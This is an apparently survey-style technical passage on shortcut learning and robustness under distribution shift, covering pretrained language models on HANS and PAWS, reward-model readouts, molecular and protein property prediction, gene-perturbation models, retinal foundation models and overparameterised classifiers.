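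Tu and colleagues fine-tuned BERT and RoBERTa in two sizes each, and trained another BERT from random weights to isolate the effect of pretraining. The accuracies are averages over five runs.

| Model | MultiNLI | HANS | QQP | PAWS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT Base, from scratch | 67.9% | 49.9% | 83.0% | 40.6% |
| BERT Base, pretrained | 84.5% | 62.5% | 90.8% | 36.1% |
| BERT Large, pretrained | 86.2% | 71.4% | 91.3% | 40.1% |
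| RoBERTa Base, pretrained | 87.4% | 74.1% | 91.5% | 42.6% |
| RoBERTa Large, pretrained | 89.1% | 77.1% | 89.0% | 39.5% |

Pretraining raised accuracy on HANS from chance to between 62% and 77%, but made little difference on PAWS. Tu and colleagues trace both results to counterexamples in the training data. In 727 of MultiNLI's 393,000 training pairs, about one in 540, the first sentence contains every word of the second but does not imply it.

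To test this explanation, they removed the pairs without an implication, starting with those that shared the most words. After they removed 6.4%, most of the pretrained models were close to chance on HANS, like the model trained from scratch. Removing the same number of random examples had no such effect. The 6.4% includes many more pairs than the 727 with complete overlap, so pairs with partial overlap probably help too.

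The results also vary by type of HANS example, as this explanation predicts. About 85% of the 727 counterexamples belong to just one of HANS's three types. BERT Base scored 75.8% on that type, and 59.1% and 52.7% on the other two.

PAWS is harder to learn from counterexamples. QQP has only 247 of them among 364,000 pairs, and the PAWS sentences are longer and more complex than those in HANS. When Tu and colleagues trained models directly on about 12,000 examples of each kind, accuracy quickly reached 100% on HANS but rose slowly to about 90% on PAWS.

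Learning from counterexamples also takes time. Accuracy on MultiNLI stopped improving after about three passes through the data, but accuracy on HANS kept rising until about the tenth. A developer who stops training when in-distribution accuracy levels off will stop too early. The same delay appeared in the cow and camel example, where one photograph in a thousand corrected the weights very slowly.

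Tu and colleagues conclude that pretraining helps a model generalise from rare examples but does not let it extrapolate to patterns missing from the training set. This seems to contradict the rule of Cohen-Wang and colleagues, which says that pretraining helps with extrapolation but does not correct biases. The conflict is smaller than it looks, for two reasons:

- With the counterexamples removed, MultiNLI is close to a perfect spurious correlation. The starting weights then largely determine which feature the model uses, and BERT's starting weights evidently do not favour grammar over shared words.
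- With the counterexamples present, the gain on HANS may not be effective robustness. Pretraining also raised accuracy on MultiNLI by 17 points, and no model trained from scratch was accurate enough for a fair comparison.

Other ways of using the counterexamples better also helped. Tu and colleagues trained models on several related datasets at once, which raised BERT Base's accuracy from 62.5% to 68.2% on HANS and from 36.1% to 45.9% on PAWS. When they removed the counterexamples from QQP, accuracy on PAWS fell to 38.2%, so the extra datasets had mainly helped the model learn from those counterexamples. *Increasing Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Forgettable Examples* (2019) fine-tuned BERT further on examples that simpler models had forgotten during training, which improved accuracy on HANS but slightly reduced it on MultiNLI.

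These results don't show that the generative objective caused the improvement, because pretraining also exposed BERT to 16 gigabytes of text. RoBERTa Base, which was pretrained on much more text than BERT Base, improved accuracy on HANS by a further 12 points.

### Benchmarks for large language models

The models in these two studies had at most a few hundred million parameters and were all fine-tuned. Later benchmarks, such as BOSS (Yuan and colleagues, 2023), also cover much larger models that work from a prompt. *Robustness in Large Language Models* (2025) describes BOSS as covering sentiment, toxicity, implication between sentences, the recognition of names, and question answering. Each task has one large dataset for training and three shifted ones for testing. For sentiment, the training data are Amazon reviews, and one of the shifted sets contains sentences that people wrote to mislead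 existing models.

*Risk Taxonomy, Mitigation, and Assessment Benchmarks of Large Language Model Systems* (2024) reports that in-distribution and out-of-distribution performance are positively correlated on BOSS. This resembles the accuracy trend for images. The survey also reports that fine-tuning can make models for a particular domain more robust, and that ChatGPT was more robust than other models on several older datasets.

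A prompted model's score is hard to interpret as a measure of robustness. If the model was not fine-tuned on Amazon reviews, those reviews are not its training distribution, so the other three datasets are not a shift away from it. Its actual training data may include text like all four datasets, or even the test examples themselves, just as CLIP's may include sketches.

A language model prompted with a text to predict its label is also a pseudo-generative classifier, so its results are not evidence for classifying by p(x|y).

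### Classifiers with few or many examples

If models fail on HANS because they have too few counterexamples, a classifier that learns faster from small samples might help. In *Generative or Discriminative?*, Kasa and colleagues compared five kinds of text classifier: a discriminative encoder, a generative classifier, its pseudo-generative counterpart, a masked model and a diffusion model. All five used the same basic transformer and started from random weights. They were trained on nine datasets, with between 128 examples and the full training set. The diffusion model learns to restore text whose words have gradually been replaced with blanks. Like the masked model, it treats the label as a missing word.

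The best classifier depended on the amount of data and the size of the network. With one layer, every classifier was close to chance on small samples, and only the encoder kept improving with more data. With six layers, the diffusion model was best on small samples, but the encoder beat it on large ones. With twelve layers, the generative classifier and the diffusion model beat the encoder on small samples, while the masked model was best on large ones.

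The larger networks therefore partly reproduce the pattern that Ng and Jordan found for naive Bayes and logistic regression, although their theorem does not cover transformers. Similarly, placing the label before the text generally worked better with few examples, while placing it after the text worked better with many.

These results are in-distribution, so they do not show that a generative classifier will learn faster from a small group within a large dataset. Kasa and colleagues' later study of rewritten film reviews suggests that it may not. The encoder's probabilities were also well calibrated at every sample size, whereas the masked model needed a lot of data to be well calibrated. This helps the encoder under label shift, because correcting for new class frequencies requires calibrated probabilities.

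A generative classifier can also answer questions. Lewis and Fan (2019) score the whole question given each candidate answer. With c as the passage, a as an answer and q₁, q₂, … as the words of the question, Bayes' rule gives the score

log p(a|c) + Σ_t log p(q_t | a, c, q₁, …, q_{t−1}).

Suppose a passage says that Marie was born in Warsaw in 1867 and moved to Paris in 1891, and the question is "When did she move to Paris?" A discriminative model could learn to pick a date when it sees "when", and to ignore the rest of the question if the passage contains only one date. In the generative score, "when" is about equally likely given either year, but "move to Paris" is much more likely given 1891. The generative model has to account for these words in training even if "when" alone is enough to identify the answer. But it does not model the passage, so the argument applies only to shortcuts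 in the question.

### Two ways to read out a reward

A reward model learns from pairs of answers to the same prompt, where a person or another model has marked which answer they prefer. The usual loss is the log-loss, log(1 + e^(−m)), where m = r⁺ − r⁻ is the reward for the preferred answer minus the reward for the rejected one. For example, rewards of 2 and 1 give a loss of 0.31. Out-of-distribution errors matter because the language model trained with these rewards may produce answers unlike those in the preference data.

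Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, trained two versions from the same language models, with the same preferences and the same loss. For a prompt q and an answer a, the versions calculate the reward differently:

- Linear head: r = u·h(q, a), where h is the network's internal representation after it has read the whole answer, and u is a list of learned weights.
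- Log-probability: r = β log [ p(a|q) / p_ref(a|q) ], where p is the trained language model, p_ref is the same model before this training, and β is a constant.

The log-probability version is not trained generatively, although it scores every token of the answer and compares two likelihoods, as a generative classifier does. Its loss depends only on the difference between the two rewards, so the loss can fall even while both answers become less likely. The experiment therefore tests how the reward is read out of a language model, not whether learning to model the answers makes the reward model more robust.

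Razin and colleagues also tested a third version, in which the reward is the probability the language model gives to "Yes" when asked whether the answer is correct. They trained all three versions on either 2,000 preferences about general chat or 1,000 about mathematics. The table gives the percentage of pairs in which the better answer got the higher reward, averaged over six language models with 1 to 8 billion parameters and three runs each. Chance is 50%. RewardMATH and RewardBench are separate collections of preferences.

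| Training data | Test data | Linear head | Log-probability | "Yes" token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | New chat examples | 75.2 | 64.6 | 71.4 |
| Chat | Same examples, paraphrased | 68.7 | 57.9 | 66.7 |
| Chat | Same examples, in French | 64.5 | 61.6 | 66.0 |
| Chat | Same examples, in Spanish | 66.2 | 61.2 | 67.2 |
| Chat | Mathematics (RewardBench) | 51.3 | 73.7 | 49.7 |
| Chat | Mathematics (RewardMATH) | 59.4 | 59.3 | 56.5 |
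| Chat | Code | 75.4 | 83.0 | 78.6 |
| RewardMATH | New RewardMATH examples | 97.1 | 97.2 | 97.9 |
| RewardMATH | Mathematics (RewardBench) | 98.8 | 51.5 | 91.8 |
| RewardMATH | Chat | 48.7 | 47.5 | 54.0 |

After training on chat, the log-probability version was less accurate than the linear head on paraphrases and translations, but as accurate or more accurate on mathematics and code. Another language model wrote the paraphrases. They seem reliable, since Razin and colleagues checked 40 by hand and found only one that changed the meaning.

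It is less clear that paraphrasing hurt the log-probability version more, because both versions lost between 6 and 7 points of accuracy. Translation into French lowered the linear head's accuracy by 10.7 points and the log-probability version's by 3.0. The log-probability version was already less accurate before the shift. Razin and colleagues attribute this lower accuracy to the same weakness, because new chat examples also use different words from the training examples. Both versions had ranked more than 99% of the training pairs correctly, so the difference lies in how they generalise.

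The models trained on mathematics allow a better comparison, because the two versions were equally accurate on new RewardMATH examples. On the RewardBench mathematics, the linear head scored 98.8% and the log-probability version 51.5%. Razin and colleagues classify the shift from RewardMATH to RewardBench mathematics as a change of wording within the same subject.

However, the log-probability version's largest advantage, 22 points after training on chat, was also on this test set, so much of the evidence on both sides rests on the same 200 examples. Its advantage on code, which Razin and colleagues do not explain, is smaller but more consistent, at 8 points after training on chat and 14 after training on mathematics.

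### Why new wording misleads the log-probability version

Razin and colleagues explain the difference by calculating how one step of training changes the reward of an answer that is not in the training data. They assume that the internal representations stay fixed. For the linear head, the change is proportional to

h_new · (h⁺ − h⁻),

where h⁺ and h⁻ represent the preferred and rejected answers. If the network represents "certainly" much as it represents "yes", raising the reward of "yes" also raises that of "certainly".

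The log-probability version depends on the particular words. A language model gives each possible next word a score s and a probability proportional to e^s. Suppose only four one-word answers are possible, and training raises the probability of "yes" relative to "no". If the representations are fixed, training changes only the scores of these two words.

| Answer | Score before | Score after | Probability before | Probability after |
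|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | 2 | 5 | 0.37 | 0.96 |
| no | 2 | −1 | 0.37 | 0.002 |
| certainly | 1 | 1 | 0.13 | 0.018 |
| nope | 1 | 1 | 0.13 | 0.018 |

Training has made "yes" more likely and therefore "certainly" less likely, although they mean the same thing. "Nope" has become less likely by the same amount, so "certainly" and "nope" have equal rewards. Razin and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, this always happens when the training answers are single tokens. The log-probability version then stays at 50% accuracy on pairs of unseen tokens, however good the representations are, but the linear head can rank such pairs correctly if the representations are well structured.

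With longer answers, the result can be worse than chance. Suppose that preferred answers end in "the answer is yes" and rejected ones in "I say no". Training lowers the probability of other words that could follow "the answer is", such as "certainly", and raises the probability of other words that could follow "I say", such as "nope". When new answers use similar phrasing, the good answer can therefore lose reward and the bad one can gain it.

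Razin and colleagues observed such a reversal in a small experiment. They used prompts that ask whether the model agrees with a statement, with four handwritten answers that agree and four that disagree. They then tested the models on rewordings of these answers. The linear head ranked all the reworded pairs correctly, while the log-probability version ranked only about 2% correctly. All the weights could change, so the effect does not depend on fixed representations. But with only eight training answers, the wording was a far more reliable cue than it would be in a large and varied dataset.

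The version that uses the "Yes" token also ranked the reworded answers perfectly. Its reward is a word probability too, but one computed after the model has processed the whole answer, so the weakness seems to come from adding up the log-probabilities of the answer's own tokens. Two further checks by Razin and colleagues support this. The gap remained when they averaged the linear head's representations over all the tokens, and also when they left p_ref out of the log-probability reward.

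A generative text classifier also adds up log-probabilities over the tokens of its input, so it might share this sensitivity to wording. That would be consistent with GPT-2's failure on film reviews in two styles. But a generative classifier is trained to make all the text in each class likely, rather than just to rank pairs, and the experiments on reward models do not test that kind of training.

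### Checking a route without finding one

Another explanation for the log-probability version's lower accuracy is that its task is harder. Raising an answer's reward also raises its probability relative to the original model, so it might seem that the model has to learn to write good answers as well as recognise them.

Razin and colleagues tested this with Hamiltonian cycles, routes that visit every point in a network once and return to the start. Finding such a route is believed to be hard in general, although checking a proposed one is easy. Each prompt described a network of ten points, the preferred answer was a valid route, and the rejected answer was an invalid one. After training on 1,000 such examples, the log-probability version ranked 99.3% of the test pairs correctly, compared with 98.0% for the linear head. When the log-probability version generated one route for each training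 and test prompt, none was valid.

The failure to generate a route is unsurprising in itself. Ten points can be listed in 3,628,800 orders, and each valid cycle corresponds to 20 of them (ten starting points and two directions). If a network has only one valid cycle, a random order is right about once in 181,000 attempts. The model's high accuracy at ranking routes shows that it could recognise valid ones without becoming noticeably better at producing them.

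A theorem by Razin and colleagues explains how this is possible. A model can give every correct answer a reward at least δ higher than every incorrect one without multiplying the total probability of correct answers by more than e^(δ/β). If β is 0.01, as in the experiment, and δ is 0.05, this factor is e⁵, or about 148. If the original model produced a correct answer once in a billion attempts, the trained one could rank all answers correctly while producing a correct one less than once in six million attempts.

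The need to generate answers therefore does not explain the log-probability version's weakness.

### Adding a text-generation loss

To test generative training in a reward model, one has to change what the model learns, not just how the reward is read out. Yang et al. (2024) added a text-generation loss to a reward model and reported better out-of-distribution accuracy. Such a loss can take the form

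−λ log p(a⁺|q),

where a⁺ is the preferred answer and λ sets the weight of this term relative to the rest of the loss. Razin and colleagues note that the original version of the "Yes"-token method, by Zhang et al. (2025), includes a term of this form so that the model keeps its ability to write answers. They left it out of their own experiments, so the robustness of that version to new wording does not depend on it.

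The gain from a text-generation loss could have two explanations. Learning to generate the preferred answers may teach the model features that it would not learn from the preferences alone. Or the loss may keep the network close to its pretrained state, which would reduce the feature distortion that Kumar and colleagues found in fine-tuned image networks. Comparing the loss with another method of preserving the pretrained features, on the same preferences, would help to distinguish these explanations.

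Reward models that write out a judgement before giving a score are also called generative, but in a different sense. Their score comes from p(judgement | q, a), and they do not need to model p(a|q), the distribution of answers. If such a model were more robust, the reasoning it writes before the verdict could be the cause, so the result would not be evidence that modelling the inputs prevents shortcuts.

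## Molecules, proteins, cells and medical images

In chemistry, biology and medicine, unlabelled data are often plentiful, while each label may take a laboratory experiment or a specialist's time, so generative pretraining should be especially useful. Many tasks also inherently involve a distribution shift. For example, a chemist looking for a better material wants a molecule with a property that no known molecule has.

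### Molecules with extreme properties

*BOOM* (Antoniuk, Zaman and colleagues, 2025) tested how well models predict ten properties of small molecules outside the range of the training data. Eight of the properties, such as heat capacity, come from QM9, a set of about 134,000 molecules. The other two, density and heat of formation, come from a set of 10,206 molecules. For each property, the researchers held out the molecules with the rarest values, which are mostly the highest and lowest. They held out 10% of QM9 and 1,000 molecules from the smaller set.

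This is a change in p(y), but the usual correction for label shift does not help because it requires p(x|y) for every label, and the training data contain almost no molecules with the extreme values.

Three of the models were pretrained transformers that read a molecule as a line of text in SMILES notation (ethanol is "CCO"). ChemBERTa and MoLFormer had learned to fill in hidden parts of the text, and Regression Transformer had learned to predict hidden parts in varying orders. Antoniuk and colleagues fine-tuned each model with and without its pretraining. Averaged over the ten properties, pretraining reduced the in-distribution error by 31% for ChemBERTa, 35% for MoLFormer and 12% for Regression Transformer. Pretraining hardly changed the error on extreme values.

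They also measured how closely the predictions followed the true values within the upper and lower extremes, and averaged the two R² scores. Pretraining lowered this average by 39% for ChemBERTa and 53% for MoLFormer. The table gives the R² of several models, averaged over the ten properties, and shows heat capacity separately.

| Model | Input | Familiar values | Extreme values | Heat capacity, extreme values |
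|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | Chemical descriptors | 0.92 | 0.06 | 0.01 |
| Small neural network | Chemical descriptors | 0.68 | 0.26 | 0.90 |
| ChemBERTa | Text | 0.92 | 0.17 | 0.13 |
| MoLFormer | Text | 0.96 | 0.24 | 0.45 |
| ModernBERT | Text | 0.94 | 0.58 | 0.92 |
| Chemprop | Atoms and bonds | 0.96 | 0.37 | 0.46 |
| GotenNet | Atoms, bonds and distances | 0.98 | 0.63 | 0.99 |

MoLFormer and Chemprop were equally good on familiar values, but Chemprop was better on extreme ones, even though it has 200,000 parameters and MoLFormer has 48 million. For heat capacity, all seven models had an R² above 0.98 on familiar values, so those scores didn't show which models would fail on extreme ones.

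The random forest and the small neural network received the same descriptors, such as molecular weight, but only the network could predict extreme heat capacities. A random forest predicts averages of training labels, so its predictions can't leave the range of those labels, whereas a network can continue a trend. Predictions from most models in the benchmark also levelled off near the edge of the training range, which Antoniuk and colleagues describe as a known sign of shortcut learning.

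A model that takes molecules as text can do much better, as ModernBERT did. The researchers credit its newer architecture, and they did not compare ModernBERT with and without pretraining.

In another experiment, they separated the effect of having seen the test molecules from the effect of knowing the property being predicted. They trained Chemprop to predict one property of every molecule in QM9, including the test molecules. They then froze most of the network and fine-tuned the rest on a second property, leaving out the molecules with extreme values of that property. Performance on the extremes improved whenever the two properties were strongly correlated, but became much worse when their correlation was below 0.35. Having seen the test molecules was therefore not enough to improve performance on the extremes. Because the pretraining was supervised, this is only indirect evidence about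 generative pretraining.

Pretraining may be more useful for predicting lipophilicity, a measure of how a compound divides between an oily liquid and water. On 4,200 laboratory measurements, MoLFormer had the lowest error on extreme values (0.96, compared with 1.05 for Chemprop and 1.58 for a random forest), although Chemprop was slightly better on familiar values (0.46, compared with 0.47 for MoLFormer and 0.55 for the random forest). The test did not include a MoLFormer without pretraining, so its advantage on extreme values could come from its architecture.

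### Proteins with several mutations

A protein is a chain of amino acids, which biologists write as a string of letters. Protein language models learn from databases of natural proteins, often by predicting hidden or altered letters.

Li, Amini and colleagues (2024), in *Feature Reuse and Scaling*, investigated whether these models help because of what they learn in pretraining. They took frozen features from two families of model, ESM (transformers) and CARP (convolutional networks), and trained linear models on them. They compared the results with those from three controls:

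- a one-hot encoding, which records only which amino acid is at each position;
- features from the same networks with random weights;
- features from networks whose pretrained weights they had shuffled, which preserves the scale of the weights but not what the network learned.

They also checked whether the results improved with deeper layers, longer pretraining and larger models. If a model learns what a task needs during pretraining, all three should help.

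This pattern appeared only in the three tests of secondary structure, where the model predicts whether each part of the chain forms a helix, a strand or a coil. On five of the other seven tests, the pretrained features beat the controls, but deeper layers and longer pretraining brought no consistent improvement. Most of the gain came from the first three to five layers. Li, Amini and colleagues suggest that predicting hidden amino acids mainly teaches a model which positions evolve together, which is more informative about a protein's structure than about many of its functions.

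Pretraining did not help on the remaining two tests, where the test proteins had more mutations than the training proteins. One test used a protein from the shell of a virus called AAV. The models learned from variants with a single mutation and had to rank variants with more. Pretrained features beat the one-hot encoding, but so did features from random weights. The other test used GB1, part of a protein that binds to antibodies. The models learned from variants with one or two mutations and were tested on variants with three or four. Pretrained features did not beat the one-hot encoding. This test may have been too hard for any of the models, since there were only about 400 training examples.

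Pretraining did help on AAV when the training set also included double mutants. It also helped on GB1 when the models were trained on variants that worked worse than the original protein and then had to rank variants that worked better than it.

Frozen features may understate what pretraining can do. *PLMFit* (Bikias, Stamkopoulos and Reddy, 2025) repeated the AAV test, training on 1,170 single mutants and testing on 81,413 variants with more mutations. It scored each model by the rank correlation between its predictions and the measurements. The one-hot baseline scored 0.565. Frozen features averaged 0.44, although those from the ESM family did better than the rest. Fine-tuned models averaged 0.75, and all beat the baseline. The baseline also got worse much faster as the number of mutations increased.

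This seems to contradict Kumar and colleagues, who found that frozen features did better than fine-tuning on most shifted image tests. But their theory assumes that the pretrained features already suit the task, and the AAV results suggest that the features used there did not. Bikias and colleagues also used lighter forms of fine-tuning, which keep the original weights fixed and train small additions to them, and this may have limited the distortion of the pretrained features.

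On AAV, pretraining helped under the shift but brought little benefit when the test variants resembled the training ones, which looks like a gain in robustness. The gain could also partly come from having fewer labels under the shift, since the easier test had 66,066 training examples. Bikias and colleagues also did not train the same networks from random weights, the control that undermined the case for pretraining in the earlier study. On GB1 they had only 29 training examples, and the best score, 0.46, came from frozen features.

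The two studies also disagree about layers. Deeper layers helped to predict melting temperature in *PLMFit*, but not consistently in *Feature Reuse and Scaling*.

Some researchers skip the labels and treat a protein's likelihood as an estimate of its fitness, meaning how well it performs its function. They score a mutation by

log p(mutant) − log p(original).

This can fail even with an accurate model of p(x), because the likelihood also reflects which proteins biologists have chosen to sequence. Suppose a database holds ten times as many copies of one variant as of another, only because more researchers study the species that carries it. A perfect model of the database would give that variant ten times the probability, even if both worked equally well.

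Hou, Liu and colleagues (2026) report in *Understanding Language Model Scaling on Protein Fitness Prediction* that fitness predictions get worse beyond a certain model size. They find that model size, training data and random elements can all move the predicted likelihood away from real fitness. A better model of the inputs can be worse for the task, as with detecting unfamiliar images.

### Cells after a genetic change

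Biologists can switch a gene on or off and measure how the activity, or expression, of all the other genes changes. There are too many combinations of genes to test them all, so a model that predicted the results of untested changes would be valuable. Several groups have pretrained models on gene expression in millions of individual cells, typically by hiding some values and training the models to predict them from the rest.

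Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders (2025), in *Deep-learning-based gene perturbation effect prediction does not yet outperform simple linear baselines*, compared five of these pretrained models and two other deep-learning models with much simpler methods. In their first test, the models learned from 100 changes to single genes and 62 changes to pairs, then predicted the effects of 62 other pairs. The simple method adds the separate effects of the two genes:

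prediction for A and B = y_A + y_B − y_0,

where y_0 is expression in unchanged cells and y_A and y_B are expression after each single change. If a gene's expression is 2.0 normally, 2.5 after changing A and 2.8 after changing B, the prediction for both is 3.3. This method uses no data on pairs, yet every deep-learning model had a substantially higher error.

Adding the individual effects can't predict interactions, where a pair's effect differs from that sum. The researchers found 5,035 interactions among 124,000 possible ones. None of the deep-learning models identified them better than a baseline that always predicts no change from normal cells.

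The second test used changes to single genes that were absent from training. One baseline predicted the average result of all the training changes, whichever gene was involved. The other was a linear model,

Y ≈ G W Pᵀ + b,

where Y contains the expression of each gene after each change, and b is each gene's average. Each row of G describes a measured gene by ten numbers that summarise how its expression varies across the training data. Each row of P describes a changed gene in the same way, and W is the matrix the model learns. To predict the effect of a new change, the model looks up the ten numbers for the gene involved. None of the deep-learning models consistently beat either baseline.

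Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues then checked whether pretraining had produced useful features that the models' own prediction methods failed to use. They replaced G with gene descriptions taken from two of the pretrained models, scGPT and scFoundation. The linear model now beat the average, but did not consistently beat its original version. A linear model whose P came from a separate set of experiments that changed genes did consistently beat every other method. For two of the three test datasets, these experiments used a different type of cell.

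The study is limited because it used only four datasets, all from laboratory cell lines, and three of the five pretrained models were not designed for this task. The researchers also describe all the lines as cancer cells, which one model's developers had deliberately left out of its training data.

Other comparisons had similar results. *Systema* covers ten datasets and reports that simple averages performed about as well as three established methods, including scGPT. *Simple controls exceed best deep learning algorithms and reveal foundation model effectiveness* (Wong, Hill and Moccia, 2025) describes a simple baseline that outperformed the best deep-learning methods.

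Some researchers dispute the metrics. The review *Representation learning of single-cell RNA-seq data* cites several newer benchmarks with metrics on which the pretrained models do better, and describes the question as open. The choice of metric matters because a model with a larger error can be more useful. Suppose that every genetic change raises the expression of a stress gene by 2 units, and that half of the changes also raise a gene of interest by 0.5. Always predicting the average gives 2 for the stress gene and 0.25 for the gene of interest, a total error of 0.25 for each change. A model that predicts the gene of interest exactly but gives 1.5 for the stress gene has twice that error, but only this model would help a biologist choose which changes to try.

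This objection is weaker against the test on pairs. Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues got the same overall result there with other measures and other sets of genes, and predictions specific to each pair scored better in the search for interactions.

Pretrained models of cells have other uses, such as identifying cell types. Kedzierska, Crawford and colleagues (2025), in *Zero-shot evaluation reveals limitations of single-cell foundation models*, studied using these models without fine-tuning, by analysing their internal features directly. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Utilities of Foundation Models in Single‐Cell Data Analysis*, compared ten pretrained models with specialised methods on eight tasks and found no consistent advantage for the pretrained models.

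### Retinal scans from other hospitals

The results are more favourable for images of the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye. *A foundation model for generalizable disease detection from retinal images* (Zhou, Chia and colleagues, 2023) introduced RETFound, a masked autoencoder with one version for colour photographs and another for OCT scans, which show the retina in cross-section. Both were trained first on ImageNet, then on 904,170 photographs and 736,442 scans respectively. Most of the photographs and scans came from patients with diabetes at Moorfields Eye Hospital in London.

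The researchers compared RETFound with three networks of the same architecture. One was pretrained on 14 million labelled everyday images. The other two were masked autoencoders, one pretrained only on ImageNet and the other only on retinal images. They fine-tuned each network on the same labelled data.

For diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease caused by diabetes, the researchers trained models on images from one source and tested them on images from another. RETFound did best in every test, but it still lost a good deal of accuracy. When fine-tuned on images from India, it had an AUROC of 0.738 on a French set, where AUROC measures how well the model ranks patients with the disease above those without it. When fine-tuned on the French set, it reached 0.884. Both figures come from the French set, so a difference in test difficulty does not explain the gap.

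The researchers also used retinal images to predict other illnesses over the next three years. On photographs from Moorfields, RETFound had an AUROC of 0.754 for stroke, 0.794 for heart failure and 0.737 for heart attack. They then tested it on volunteers in the UK Biobank study, who differed in age and ethnicity and whose images came from different cameras. Its AUROC for stroke fell by 0.16 to about 0.59, which is not far above chance and no better than that of the network pretrained only on retinal images. It was still the best of the four models for heart attack and heart failure.

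A network could predict heart attacks from retinal scans by estimating age, because older people have more heart attacks and the retina changes with age. To test for this shortcut, Zhou and colleagues compared patients who had heart attacks (mean age 72.1) with four control groups (mean ages 66.8 to 71.9). With the youngest controls, a formula that used only age had an AUROC of 0.63, higher than that of either network pretrained only on ImageNet. RETFound's performance stayed stable as the age gap narrowed, which suggests that RETFound relied on more than age. Zhou and colleagues used real scans, however, so they could not tell which other shortcuts remained, unlike Stanley and colleagues, who used synthetic brain images.

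Pretraining on retinal images clearly helped, but it is less certain that the generative objective was responsible. The masked autoencoder did better on most tasks than the four contrastive and related methods the researchers tried in its place, but two of those four used a different architecture, and the researchers advise caution. One alternative, DINO, scored 0.866 at predicting which patients would develop a severe form of macular degeneration in their second eye, slightly above the masked autoencoder's best result of 0.862.

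The reported uncertainty is also too small for some of these comparisons. It comes from training each network five times and testing it on the same patients, so it measures variation between training runs, not how much the results would change with other patients.

*Detection of Disease Features on Retinal OCT Scans Using RETFound*, an independent test, reports that RETFound and an ordinary network, a ResNet-50, were about equally good at detecting signs of disease, such as the deposits called drusen. This result concerns accuracy on one task and doesn't show how well either network would do on scans from another hospital. RETFound's results also don't bear directly on generative classifiers like the one that did well at the new hospital in Camelyon17, because RETFound outputs p(y|x) after fine-tuning.

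### Why pretraining helps in some fields and not others

The difference between the fields could depend largely on whether the pretraining data include inputs like those in the test, and whether predicting hidden parts of an input requires knowledge of the property that matters. The entries in the middle columns of the table are judgements rather than measurements.

| Task | Does pretraining cover the test inputs? | Is the pretraining task related to the label? | Benefit |
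|---|---|---|---|
| Molecules, extreme properties | Probably | Weakly | None on average |
| Proteins, secondary structure | Yes | Strongly | Clear, and grows with pretraining |
| Proteins, many mutations | Partly | Partly | Mostly after fine-tuning |
| Cells, pretrained on unchanged cells | No | Weakly | Small |
| Cells, pretrained on other genetic changes | Partly | Strongly | Consistent |
| Retinal images, new sources | Partly | Partly | Clear, but large losses remain |

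The molecular results conflict with the rule that pretraining helps a model extrapolate, unless the rule applies only to unfamiliar inputs. In BOOM, the model must predict unfamiliar labels. Suppose heat capacity is 2 units per atom and the training molecules have at most 8 atoms. If pretraining has produced a feature that counts atoms, a linear head can correctly predict 18 for a molecule with 9 atoms. But if the feature only separates large molecules from small ones, the head gives every large molecule the same prediction. Both features might be equally useful for filling in missing symbols, in which case the pretraining objective wouldn't favour the one that extrapolates.

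Models of cells may need data from interventions. A model trained on unchanged cells can learn that two genes are usually active together, but data from these cells do not generally show whether switching off one gene would affect the other. Experiments that change genes provide this information, even when they use another cell type, as long as the genes affect each other in similar ways in both types. Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues found that predictions based on such experiments were more accurate for genes that behaved more similarly in the two cell types.

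## Over-parameterisation and model size

Chemprop predicted extreme molecular properties better than MoLFormer with less than a hundredth of the parameters. The two models differ in too many other ways to show whether size itself was a handicap, but there is reason to suspect that size encourages shortcuts. An over-parameterised classifier has enough parameters to fit every training label exactly, usually in many different ways. One solution might recognise the cow, while another recognises grass and memorises the few cows on beaches. Both have zero training error, so the training procedure determines which one the classifier learns.

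A generative model must fit the inputs as well as the labels, which should rule out many of these solutions. If surplus capacity causes shortcuts, this could be one reason for generative classifiers to do better.

### Larger networks and the worst group

In *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations*, Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) trained classifiers of increasing size on CelebA and Waterbirds. For CelebA, they varied the width of a small ResNet. For Waterbirds, they trained logistic regression on between 1 and 10,000 random features computed from the features of a frozen pretrained network. Each random feature is a random weighted sum of the network's features, with negative values set to zero.

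They also reweighted the training loss, dividing each example's loss by its group's share of the training set, so that blond men, for example, counted as much in total as any other group. The table gives worst-group error on test data, including artificial data described below.

| Data | Reweighted, best small model | Reweighted, models that fit every label | Ordinary training, any size |
|---|---|---|---|
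| CelebA | 25.6% | above 60% | above 50% |
| Waterbirds | 26.6% | 42.4% at best | about 44% |
| Artificial | 28.5% | about 55% | above 48% |

Larger models had lower average error but, with reweighting, higher worst-group error. The smallest CelebA network misclassified 12.4% of the training examples in its worst group and 25.6% of the test examples. The largest networks made no training errors, yet misclassified more than 60% of the test examples in their worst group. They had learned the minority training examples in a way that did not generalise.

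Without reweighting, worst-group error was high at every model size. Li and colleagues cite this work as evidence that a larger discriminative model can do worse under a shift, but they trained their own standard networks without group reweighting. The finding that applies to such networks is that size made little difference.

### Why memorising the minority can win

The artificial data had 3,000 training examples, each with 100 core values and 100 spurious values. The spurious values agreed with the label in 90% of the examples and were much less noisy than the core values. When Sagawa and colleagues replaced the spurious values with pure noise, larger models no longer did worse on the worst group. The same happened when the majority and minority groups were equally large, or when the spurious values were noisy enough relative to the core values.

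One explanation starts from the max-margin solution, the smallest weights that give every training example a margin of at least 1. A model can memorise an example by placing weight on its noise, but this makes the weights larger, so training tends towards the rule that requires less memorising.

A simplified calculation shows how the two conditions matter. It uses 1,000 training examples, each with a spurious feature of +1 or −1 and a core feature drawn from N(y, 1). There are enough noise features that each example's noise vector is perpendicular to all the others, and each noise vector has length 1. The model can then use an example's noise to raise its margin by c without changing the other examples' margins. Doing so adds c² to the squared length of the weight vector.

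Suppose the spurious feature disagrees with the label in 100 of 1,000 examples. A weight of 1 on this feature gives the other 900 a margin of 1 and these 100 a margin of −1. Each of the 100 needs 2 more from its noise, which adds 4 to the squared norm of the weights, so the total is 1 + 100 × 4 = 401. A weight of 0.8 lowers the total slightly, to 361. A rule based on the core feature has to make up for noise in both groups, and its squared norm is at least about 463.

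| Minority examples out of 1,000 | Standard deviation of core feature | Lowest cost, spurious feature only | Lowest cost, core feature only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 41 | 463 |
| 100 | 1 | 361 | 463 |
| 100 | 0.5 | 361 | 79 |
| 500 | 1 | 1,000 | 463 |

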